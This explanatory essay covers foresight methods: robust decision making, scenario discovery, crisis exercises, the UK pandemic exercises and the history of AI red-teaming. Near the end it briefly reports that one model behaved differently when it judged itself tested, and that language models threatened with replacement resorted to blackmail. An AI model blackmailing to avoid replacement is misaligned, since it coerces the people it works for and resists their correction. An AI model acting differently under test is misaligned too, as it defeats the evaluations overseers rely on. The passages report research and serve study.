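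Lempert and colleagues intended the method for deep uncertainty. By this they meant that analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable different conditions are, or how to value the outcomes. The analysis has four ingredients, which the invented ministry might fill in as follows:

- **Policy levers**, which it controls: the cash subsidy, payments to transport firms, and practice days in shops.
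- **Uncertainties**, which it does not control: the length of outages, the share of shops accepting cash, and the supply of spare terminals.
- **Relationships**, which connect the two to outcomes: a model of how quickly households run out of food when they cannot pay.
- **Measures** of success: the annual cost, and the number of households unable to buy food.

The computer picks a value for every uncertainty, simulates each plan under those conditions, and records the results, then repeats this for thousands of other combinations of values. Analysts often compare the plans by their regret. When the measure is cost, a plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan in that future.

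Three futures are enough to show the arithmetic. The figures below are invented annual costs in millions, including harm from outages, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | No long outage | Two-day outage | Week-long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon cash | 0 (0) | 40 (0) | 400 (280) |
| Keep the whole cash system | 100 (100) | 105 (65) | 120 (0) |
| Keep a small cash reserve | 30 (30) | 45 (5) | 150 (30) |

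Abandoning cash is the cheapest plan in two of these three futures but disastrous in the third. The small reserve is never the cheapest, but its regret never exceeds 30. It is therefore a robust plan, one that performs acceptably across many different futures, though it may be best in none.

Regret depends on which plans people have thought of. If nobody had suggested the small reserve, keeping the whole cash system would have had the lowest maximum regret, at 100. Regret also leaves out probability, which can make a plan look better than it is. If only the first and last futures are possible, the small reserve costs less on average than abandoning cash only when the chance of a week-long outage is above about 11%. On these figures, a minister with good reason to put the chance at 1% should abandon cash. This calculation is useful even when experts cannot agree on the exact probability, because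 they need only discuss whether it is above or below 11%.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and environmental damage over the twenty-first century. They found that none of the strategies fixed in advance, from staying the course to a crash effort, was robust. A strategy called "Safety Valve" did better. It set an environmental milestone but let policymakers relax it if the cost rose too high. The team then searched for the futures in which Safety Valve performed worst and tested it against surprises missing from the original set.

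Adaptive plans of this kind also use signposts. The ministry could start with the small reserve and commit to enlarging it if outages exceed a stated number of hours a year. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describe how seven American states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still presents the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

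### Finding the conditions for failure

A database of ten thousand runs is hard to interpret directly, so scenario discovery reduces it to a few descriptions. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes the method as using algorithms to identify sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes. Bryant and Lempert gave a fuller account in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). The "box" is a set of limits on the uncertain conditions, such as an outage of more than three days and fewer than 10% of shops accepting cash.

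Two measures show how well a box describes the failures. Coverage is the share of all the plan's failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box in which the plan fails. Suppose that the ministry tests a plan in 1,000 futures and it fails in 100 of them:

| Conditions | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage over three days | 300 | 90 | 90% | 30% |
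| The same, and under 10% of shops accept cash | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| The same, and no spare terminals | 40 | 38 | 38% | 95% |

The box in the top row covers most of the failures but also includes 210 futures in which the plan works. The plan almost always fails in the bottom row's box, but that box misses 62 of the 100 failures. No calculation can determine which box is best. A ministry choosing what to prepare for may want high coverage, while an official who needs a signpost for an emergency order may want high density. Software such as TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport modellers, therefore offers users a series of boxes to choose from.

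One common algorithm starts with a box containing every future. It repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing slices whose removal raises the proportion of failures in the box. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, uses an example with 882 futures, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first box the algorithm finds contains 45 futures, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. Defining that box requires limits on six conditions, and few officials could keep all six in mind. The other 44 cases lie outside the box and need a separate description.

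A density of 75% means that the plan failed in three-quarters of the futures the analyst generated inside the box. This figure is easy to mistake for a probability, but it depends on which futures the analyst generated. Including more futures with ten-day outages might have raised it, even with no change in the country itself.

Scenario discovery addresses the complaint, mentioned in the lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025), that people often see scenarios written by hand as arbitrary or biased. In the two-axis method, the group chooses the important uncertainties before writing anything, whereas in scenario discovery it learns from the results which uncertainties separate success from failure, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested scenarios produced this way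 in two experiments and in interviews with decision-makers. Participants in the experiments preferred more accurate scenarios, which is encouraging but does not show that they would make better decisions with them.

A computer can vary only what someone has put into the model. If the ministry's model has no variable for lapsed identity papers, ten million runs will not reveal the pensioner's problem, though a premortem might. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) observe in *Anticipating futures* that formal methods often miss key events, and that analysts need a narrative to explain their results to others.

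*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a paper from Stanford's existential-risk programme, converts five stories of catastrophe into changes in 19 indicators up to 2075. It defines a "high" impact as a 50% change in an indicator's growth rate. In its projections, the world recovers within 25 years from any single catastrophe but heads towards extinction if three to five occur together and amplify one another. These results depend heavily on the assumed sizes of the shocks and of the interaction between them, so adding numbers to the stories does not make them reliable. The paper's climate story reduces humanity to a fifth of its 2025 population, but the economic projections do not model deaths, so the finding that the world recovers from a single catastrophe is weak evidence about survival.

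### Simulated societies

In the ministry's model, the analyst sets the share of shops that accept cash. In an agent-based model, that share results from the decisions of simulated shopkeepers and customers, called agents, who react to one another. Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery* lists agent-based models among the technique's applications, so analysts can search thousands of simulated societies for the conditions that lead to failure.

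A very small version shows why the interactions matter. Ten shops stand on a street. The first stops taking cash whatever the others do, the second stops once one shop has stopped, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up refusing cash. If the second shopkeeper instead waits until two others have stopped, only the first shop stops and the other nine still take cash. Yet the average number of shops that a shopkeeper waits for has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain how one crowd could riot while a nearly identical one did not.

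Modellers have traditionally written the agents' rules by hand. Some now use language models as agents instead, giving each one a description of a person and letting it decide in words what to do. In *AgentSociety* (2025), Piao and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 such agents to study political polarisation, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane. These agents would appeal to the invented ministry because they can react to things nobody has written a rule for, such as a minister's clumsy appeal for calm during an outage.

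Their fluency also makes mistakes harder to notice. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed this kind of research in 2025 and found that many studies relied on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. A simulated shopkeeper can give a convincing reason for closing early when real shopkeepers would stay open. If one language model plays every part, the agents may also share its errors and differ less from one another than real people do. That could matter a lot in cases like the ten shops, where the outcome depended on one shopkeeper being slightly different from the rest.

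To validate the simulation better, the modellers would start with a past outage. They would set up the town as it was the day before, run the simulation, and compare the results with records of how many shops closed and how soon the cash machines emptied. If they used a language model, they would need an outage that was absent from its training text, since the model might otherwise reproduce what was reported. They should also check whether the result holds when they change the wording or use a different language model. A harder test would be to predict the effect of an intervention. If supermarkets held a practice day in twenty towns chosen at random, the modellers could write down how they expected those towns to differ from others in the next outage, then compare that prediction with what happened.

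A simulation that passed these tests for two-day outages might still be wrong about a month-long one, when people would be hungry and might stop trusting their neighbours. The invented country has no records of an outage that long. The ministry could still use the simulation to find out which facts it needs. If the simulated outcome depends on how many shops would refuse cash after the first few did, officials can ask the shopkeepers.

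## Exercises and games that rehearse a crisis

Shopkeepers asked what they would do in a long outage may answer sincerely and still be wrong, because their actions would depend on what the banks, suppliers and police did first. Planners can bring these people together to act out the crisis. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do in their roles during a simulated crisis. In a wargame, some players work against the others, and an umpire decides what each side's moves achieve.

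### How a tabletop exercise runs

Suppose the ministry in the invented country wants to rehearse a weekend without the payment network. It invites the network's operator, the central bank, a supermarket chain, a hospital and a mayor. The participants play their own roles and bring their organisations' real emergency plans. A facilitator reveals a prewritten timeline piece by piece. After each piece, called an inject, the players have ten minutes to decide what to do and tell whoever needs to know. Observers record the decisions and the delays.

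| Simulated time | New information | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Every terminal in the country stops | The operator could switch to its backup, but that would erase the last hour of payments, so it asks the ministry for permission. The ministry asks the central bank how much money is at stake. The central bank asks the operator. |
| Friday, 11 p.m. | The backup fails too | The central bank releases its emergency banknotes and calls for 15 vans to deliver them. |
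| Saturday, 8 a.m. | Queues form outside the shops | The supermarket chain calls for 20 vans to take change to its branches, and the hospital calls for five so that it can pay its staff in cash. The country's two cash-transport firms own 25 vans between them. |
| Saturday, noon | Some families have run out of food | The mayor offers to issue vouchers, but nobody in the room knows whether a mayor can commit public money. |

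In the debrief, the players go back over the timeline and compare what they had expected of one another. They then agree who will deal with each problem and by when.

Each plan looks sound on its own, since none needs more than 25 vans. The shortage appears only when the players carry out all three on the same morning. The operator's rule about asking permission is sensible too, but it leaves three organisations waiting for each other all Friday evening. A premortem could have found these problems if somebody had thought of them, whereas in an exercise the players run into them while trying to do their jobs.

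A tabletop exercise leaves out most of the physical work. The supermarket manager can announce that staff will take cash without anyone having to find the change or add up a bill by hand. The yearly practice day suggested in the premortem would test whether staff can do those tasks.

### Wargames

Unlike a flood, a hostile group might react to what the government does. In a wargame about a payment network, one team defends the network and another tries to keep it down. The teams usually sit apart, so each knows only what it could find out in a real crisis. If the defenders announce that they are switching to the backup, the attackers can attack it on their next turn. The defenders then learn that their public announcements help the other side, which they would probably not have learned from an exercise with a fixed timeline.

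An umpire decides whether each move works, either by using written rules and dice or by judging from experience. Rules make games easier to compare, while an experienced umpire can handle moves the designers didn't anticipate. Either way, the game's makers supply part of the result. If the rules give each attack a 40% chance of success and the attackers get three attempts, at least one will succeed in about 78% of games, however good or bad real attackers are.

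Games about artificial intelligence need the same caution. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of work at the Cambridge centre, teams act as governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, runs a tabletop exercise in which someone also plays the AI systems. If the teams race one another in game after game, the organisers learn how those players behaved under the roles, goals and rules they were given, but not how fast AI will advance or how much a real company would gain by being first, because the designers set both before play began.

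Players can also discover facts that somebody can check afterwards. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes what policymakers learned from Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Hospitals lacked spare capacity for a surge of patients, and state and federal authorities clashed over policy. An official can count hospital beds and look up who holds which legal powers without relying on the game. An exercise gives much better evidence about the world when people can confirm its findings this way.

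### What the British pandemic exercises exposed

A weakness exposed by an exercise may never be fixed, or the fix may make no difference when a crisis comes. The United Kingdom has an unusually full record of each stage, from exercise to crisis, because it held a series of pandemic exercises before Covid-19 and a public inquiry later took evidence about them.

Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. A vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. According to *Annex B* (2020), Public Health England's report on the exercise, more than 950 people took part, including staff from government departments, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships that plan for local emergencies. It was a command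 post exercise, so participants worked from their usual offices where possible, contacted one another by phone and email, and arranged most of their own meetings. Their work fed into four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and ministers chaired two of them.

The participants found real versions of the van shortage. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders questioned whether care providers could support those patients. Local groups relied on the same few specialists for work such as managing large numbers of deaths, and several groups would have needed them at once. Public Health England had enough emergency management staff to cover the areas taking part, but not the whole country.

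The national strategy, written in 2011, also referred to plans or organisations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on what their staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic.

These findings need some care because several organisations were using new or draft plans that their staff had not trained with. Poor performance in those cases may reflect the lack of training more than flaws in the plans. Most of the eight local forums had also revised and practised their plans because the exercise was coming. That preparation was useful in itself, but it means those forums may have been better prepared than the rest of the country.

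Officials learned much less about the public. There was no live news coverage, so the players considered mass burials and rationing of hospital treatment without facing anyone's reaction. Public Health England called the assumptions about public behaviour unsubstantiated. Two experts on health inequality examined material from 12 exercises for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) and found no mention of the specific needs of vulnerable people. As with the pensioner whose identity papers had lapsed, there was nobody in the room to raise those needs.

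Some weaknesses recurred across exercises. In an earlier Cygnus exercise in Wales in 2014, the most serious failing was the capacity of adult social care. Participants found the same problem across the UK two years later. According to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, witnesses told the Inquiry in 2025, shortly before the next national exercise, that social care was still vulnerable.

### From finding to repair

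Four months after Cygnus, a ministerial subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, which Theresa May, then prime minister, called the greatest risk the country faced. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. The subcommittee asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which planned work on hospitals, social care, excess deaths and emergency legislation. The board's plan left out three ideas from the subcommittee's meeting: having non-essential workers stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and considering more radical ways to control transmission.

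In August 2017 the head of the government's civil contingencies team warned that the work lacked resources. The deadline then slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. The subcommittee did not meet again after February 2017. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. It tried to restart its work in November 2019 and next met on 23 January 2020.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board reassuring because it showed the work was under way. Setting up a body to fix a weakness can therefore make things worse for a while if people stop worrying before anyone has fixed it.

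In February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, and agreed 12 actions. One was to develop a test procedure with a plan for increasing capacity. Another was to write a briefing paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak the year before. The health department was responsible for assigning each action to someone, but it never did. Officials carried out some of the actions in part, but did not complete the South Korean paper or the planning for quarantine.

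The government described its record more favourably. In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* makes much the same claim. This could be true even if many of the weaknesses remained. For example, one Cygnus lesson was that officials should examine the possibility of expanding social care premises and staffing (document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), which they could do without adding any beds.

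One repair that did work after Cygnus was a draft law. Participants in the exercise had listed the legal changes they would need, building on earlier work by the health department, and officials afterwards drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. According to the UK government (2026), that draft supplied the initial framework for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Ministers still had to add powers that it lacked. A draft law was probably easier to achieve than spare capacity in social care because a small team could finish it, and it then cost little to keep. Care homes would have needed money for extra staff every year, even in years without a pandemic.

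Another partial success followed an Ebola exercise in March 2015. Four hospital centres were confident that they could each treat one patient but had serious difficulties with several at once. Shortly afterwards, the health service created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which commissioned four new two-bed centres for airborne diseases. The Inquiry counted the programme as a notable success for small outbreaks. The programme was not designed for a pandemic and could not have coped with one.

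Secrecy made it harder to fix the weaknesses that the exercises had found. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body had gone to court, and did not learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local planning. Private care providers could not study the Cygnus findings either, although hospitals' plans depended on care homes taking their patients.

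### The wrong disease and the wrong week

Critics say that British planners rehearsed for influenza and then faced a different disease. The Inquiry largely agreed, calling the narrow focus of Cygnus a fundamental flaw and finding that none of the four nations had rehearsed a large outbreak of an emerging infectious disease. As a result, nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

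Cygnus's late start was a problem, as well as its choice of disease. The exercise began in the seventh week, when the virus had already spread widely, so the players had no chance to practise stopping it early. That gap would have mattered in an influenza pandemic too. The 2011 strategy had the same limitation, as it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks and gave too little attention to preventing them.

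Planners had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, eight months before Cygnus. Participants discussed isolation at home, quarantine in hotels and the legal right to restrict people's movements, but the simulated outbreak stopped at 50 confirmed cases. Cygnus simulated a national outbreak but not an attempt to contain it. The Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had connected the two exercises and considered how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

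At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria of the OECD described Denmark's "Pandora Cell", a group of experts whose job during a crisis is to work out how things could get worse and give crisis managers three to five concrete problems to look for. A similar group could use the reports of two exercises to design a third that combines them.

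Santamaria also described how the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden had planned for consequences that different emergencies share, such as disruption to transport or health care. Exercises can do the same. In the invented country, rehearsing a weekend without payments would be useful whether the cause was a software fault, a flood or an attack. Much of what Cygnus exposed, such as the pressure on social care, also applied to Covid-19. Measures to stop a disease are more specific, because they depend on how it spreads and whether people can pass it on before they feel ill.

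Rehearsing a single case too often can also do harm. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Kanwisher argued that planning for one encouraged the country to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, making accidental use more likely. As far as the Inquiry's evidence shows, British planners' attention to influenza had no comparable side effect and mostly took up time they could have spent on something else.

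### Whether the response improved

Britain's early response to Covid-19 was poor in the areas that the exercises had neglected or where officials had not followed up their lessons. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* covers the Inquiry's later report on testing and tracing, which found that scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020 but that the country had no widespread testing system for several months. Britain abandoned community testing and contact tracing in March because it lacked tests, equipment and processing capacity. The government eventually built a system that the Inquiry judged extremely effective.

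Completing the actions from Alice might have helped. In September 2020 the health department acknowledged that it might have begun building testing systems earlier if it had better understood Asian countries' responses. South Korea had built a network of public and private laboratories after its MERS outbreak, and in January 2020 it was detecting Covid-19 cases and isolating possible carriers.

British officials discussed the South Korean outbreak during Exercise Alice, so they had much of the same information as their South Korean counterparts. But South Koreans had lived through the outbreak, which probably made it easier to justify paying for laboratories that might stand idle. The two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much a better exercise would have achieved.

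It is just as hard to tell what Cygnus achieved. Nobody knows how Britain would have responded without it, and the draft law is the clearest example of a specific piece of follow-up work that helped in 2020. Any later difference between the eight local forums that took part and the other 34 could have come from earlier preparation, because six of the eight had already exercised their influenza plans since 2014, and better-prepared areas may have been more willing to join.

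Evaluations written soon after an exercise cannot settle whether it improves performance in a real emergency. Public Health England both ran Cygnus and wrote the report, using comments from participants and evaluators and its own staff's judgement. Such comments are good evidence that a plan is missing or out of date, but weak evidence that anyone will perform better in the next emergency, particularly several years later, when many participants have changed jobs. The army cadets' premortems gave better evidence of performance, but only on small tasks with immediate results.

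The invented ministry could test its exercise with the same kind of random trial as the practice days, comparing towns that had held one with towns that had not. It would also need to record which problems each town had fixed since the exercise. Otherwise, if the two groups did equally badly, nobody could tell whether the exercise had failed to reveal the important weaknesses or the towns had found them but not fixed them.

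### Exercise Pegasus

The UK's next national pandemic exercise took place on three days in September and October 2025. Ministers told Parliament that it simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. Each day covered a different phase: the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage. Thousands of people from all four nations took part.

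The design addressed some of the criticism of Cygnus. Participants began before the disease had spread widely, and the organisers deliberately chose a scenario unlike earlier pandemics, as the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains. Government planners now consider five routes of transmission, including touch, contaminated food or water, and insects.

In its early findings from Pegasus, the UK government reported that decision-making roles needed to be clearer, particularly for local organisations, and that departments needed to coordinate better over who should get protective equipment first. Local resilience forums had already asked for clarity on both subjects before the exercise began. After Cygnus, Public Health England had recommended a single document setting out who does what in a pandemic. The Cabinet Office produced a new document of this kind for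 central government in 2025 and is now revising it in light of Pegasus.

Legislation again looks more promising. The health department had already worked out which powers a future pandemic might require, which proved valuable during the exercise. It plans to finish a draft bill by March 2027, with separate parts that ministers could choose from to suit any kind of pandemic. This should reduce the problem of 2020, when the draft written for influenza did not go far enough.

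No pandemic has yet tested whether Pegasus improved the country's response, but the government's handling of the findings is easier to judge. The Inquiry had recommended holding a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and following them with an action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Ministers put some early lessons from Pegasus into a new national strategy in March 2026, almost five months after the last of its three days. They scheduled the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after that day, partly because they had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer. Local planners therefore had to begin revising their plans with only the early findings.

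## How rehearsing a society's failure differs from technical red-teaming

Technical red-teaming, a practice in computer security, is closely related to the wargame in which one team tries to keep a payment network down. A red team is authorised to try to make a particular system fail, in order to find faults that someone can fix. The network's operator might hire a red team to break into its software, and a favourable report would reassure the ministry. But the ministry would learn little from it about what happens when the software works perfectly and its owner decides that some people may not use it.

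### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In RAND's Cold War simulations, the red team played the Soviet Union. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with the term and think the colour came from the Soviet Union. In both accounts, red teaming meant thinking like the enemy to look for weaknesses in one's own defences.

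Armies later used the idea to challenge their own thinking as well. After the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against whatever its analysts believed. The US Army eventually trained officers in similar techniques at Fort Leavenworth.

Computer security adopted the attacker's role. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers to test classified systems. A glossary kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still describes a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation. They aim to help the defenders, known as the blue team, by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

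NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", without mentioning an adversary. The testing often takes place in a controlled environment with the developers' help. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used the same words and also mentioned adversarial methods, discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*.

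Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team starts with a harm that could result from a product's use, works backwards to the ways someone could bring it about, and then tries them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), testers should decide beforehand what they are testing, which threat they are imitating, what kind of vulnerability they are looking for, and what will count as success.

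In one of Microsoft's tests, the team found that an outdated component in a video-processing service could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testers and developers often repeat this process several times, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

### The payment network tested both ways

Suppose the operator in the invented country gives a red team three weeks to attack its software. The team finds an old program that would let an outsider read customers' balances. The operator replaces the program, the team repeats the attack, and it fails.

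The ministry then rehearses a different problem. In its scenario, the network's owner decides that people in one border province commit too much fraud and closes the accounts of all 40,000 residents. The software works as designed and refuses each payment in under a second. The ministry asks a grocer, a wholesaler, a mayor, a judge, a manager from the network and several residents to act out the first month.

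On the first day, residents buy food with the cash they have at home or ask relatives elsewhere to pay. By the second week, the grocer still takes cash but cannot restock, because the wholesaler accepts only network payments. The network owner's fraud software flags the relatives, who are suddenly buying food for two households, and closes their accounts too. One resident decides to sue, but the judge realises that the court accepts its filing fee only through the network.

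| | Red-teaming the software | Rehearsing the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **What people test** | The network's software | How shops, courts and households cope when some people cannot pay |
| **Adversary** | Usually a pretend attacker | None needed, since the owner may be acting lawfully |
| **Sign of failure** | An outsider reads a balance | Residents cannot buy food, though the owner may say the network worked |
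| **Repeating the test** | The team can run the same attack again | The players remember the first session, and new players may act differently |
| **Reaction to the result** | The software stays the same until someone changes it | Residents, shops and the owner may all change what they do |
| **Time span** | Weeks, on the current version | Months or years of imagined events |
| **Who can repair the fault** | The operator | The owner, the wholesaler, the court and parliament, each in part |

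Some of these differences are less sharp than the table suggests. Microsoft's red team imitates not only attackers but also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when nobody was trying to provoke it.

Red teams can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Most security faults are easy to reproduce and grade, whereas harms such as stereotyping are a matter of judgement and may appear only some of the time. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, since one picture of a male boss would not establish bias. The ministry cannot gather this kind of evidence, because it would have to close the province's accounts many times and record how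 often people went hungry.

Unlike ordinary software, an AI may behave differently because someone is testing it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that one of Anthropic's models often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A society reacts to the findings as well as to the test. If a ministry announced that a grocer would run out of stock in the second week of the rehearsed failure, residents might start hoarding, or the grocer's wholesaler might agree to take cash.

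Red-team findings go out of date quickly. Ahmad and colleagues warn that results from an early version of a model may be useless once its developer has improved it or added safeguards. By contrast, the judge's finding about the filing fee will hold until somebody changes the rule, which could take years if nobody notices it.

The most practical difference is who can make the repair. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the company gives its product teams the resources to deal with them. Even in this simpler setting, Gillespie and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the problems that red teams found have been fixed. In the province, the owner could reopen the accounts immediately but closed them on purpose. The filing fee may therefore be the rehearsal's most useful finding, because a justice minister can let people pay it in cash without first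 settling the argument about fraud.

### Red-teaming with a wider range of people

Some AI researchers have tried to bring social questions into red-teaming by changing who does it. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people try to make a language model break a safety policy over 8,360 conversations. Each person received randomly generated instructions on which rule to attack. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target, so that the attacks would not cluster around whatever the testers happened to think of.

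Other participants judged whether the model had broken the rule. Judges from the targeted group said it had in 45% of cases, and judges from outside it said so in 39%. Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When two judges disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons before giving a verdict.

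This is good evidence that the choice of judges affects how many failures a red team reports, but it is still a test of one model against its developer's rules. In the invented country, the pensioner with lapsed identity papers could join a red team and show that the network's appeal form is impossible to complete, but nobody would ask her whether she should have to fill in an appeal form to get food.

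Weidinger and colleagues also compared the *STAR* conversations with ones that real users had flagged for bad behaviour. Requests for advice or recommendations made up about 30% of the flagged conversations but only about 1% of those in *STAR*. This is partly because the *STAR* instructions pointed people towards hate speech, stereotypes and medical topics, but the share was even lower in two earlier red-teaming exercises with more open instructions. People trying to break a model seem to find different problems from people trying to use it. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly recommends field testing alongside red-teaming to see which vulnerabilities turn up in regular use.

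Gillespie and colleagues focus more on the red team itself, asking who decides what counts as harm, who does the testing, and how hours of provoking vile answers affect the testers. They compare the work with content moderation on social media, where companies began by relying on their own engineers and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Their essay draws on earlier research rather than a new study, so it shows that these questions matter but does not measure how often AI companies repeat the mistake. Attacking a model cannot answer these questions, because they concern the company's choices about staff, pay and secrecy.

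### Red-teaming a whole project

Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming an AI system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. They complain that AI companies mostly test finished models, although many failures begin with decisions made before anyone writes code. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and might act out a future in which the system succeeds technically but fails socially.

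A team like this could have found the problem in the border province before the network opened. Its work would be close to a premortem, which Majumdar and colleagues recommend as part of the same effort. They argue that red-teaming began as a broad exercise in critical thinking and that the AI industry has narrowed it. Their account fits the military tradition, at least in its later years. It fits the computer-security tradition less well, because the first evaluators at the National Security Agency were looking for ways into particular systems. The proposal is untested, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate.

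There is a practical case for keeping the narrower meaning of "red-teaming". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* that people now use the term for all kinds of AI testing, which would leave any legal requirement for red-teaming open to interpretation. If parliament in the invented country required the network's owner to "red-team" it, the owner could meet the requirement with three weeks of attacks on the software. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed the industry's practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

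Whether the people who receive the findings can act on them matters more than what the exercise is called. Majumdar's red team works for an organisation that can redesign or cancel its product. Once shops, wages and courts all depend on the network, no single organisation can end that dependence. A broad red team is therefore most useful before launch, when the owner still controls most of what could go wrong.

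### Threat modelling

Before a red team attacks anything, its members usually work out what is worth attacking. This step is called threat modelling, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks and vulnerabilities. *Polycritical Foresight*, an article in the independent newsletter Reality Studies, reduces it to five questions: what you are protecting, who might attack it, where it is weak, how the attack could happen, and what would reduce the risk.

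Planners can ask these questions about a whole society, because none of them mentions software. Threatcasting, a method that Natalie Vanatta and Brian David Johnson proposed in 2018, is roughly this kind of exercise. Participants write scenarios about threats from adversaries ten years ahead, name early signposts that a threat is developing, and work backwards to what someone could do now.

Reality Studies argues that ordinary scenario work needs this help because it often treats crises as events nobody caused, when many result from somebody's deliberate choice. The criticism applies to the ministry's four earlier scenarios, in which long outages were either common or rare but nobody had caused them.

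Focusing on adversaries can hide other dangers, though. Officials asked who might attack the network will probably list criminals and foreign governments, but not its owner, which runs the network under contract and sits on their committees. It would be better to ask who can stop people from paying, which puts the owner first on the list and the ministry itself second. Reality Studies acknowledges that threat modelling suits systems with clear boundaries and can become messy at a global scale, where it may create false precision or undue suspicion. Officials may also leave out a government's own contractor simply because naming it as a threat is politically awkward.

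### Failures that no single repair removes

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that red teams could not find and fix society's problems with AI simply by testing every model thoroughly. Their argument begins with experiments in which language models, given conflicting goals or threatened with replacement in a simulated company, resorted to blackmail. Sornette and colleagues think the models had learned something true about human beings, though many people took the blackmail as a malfunction.

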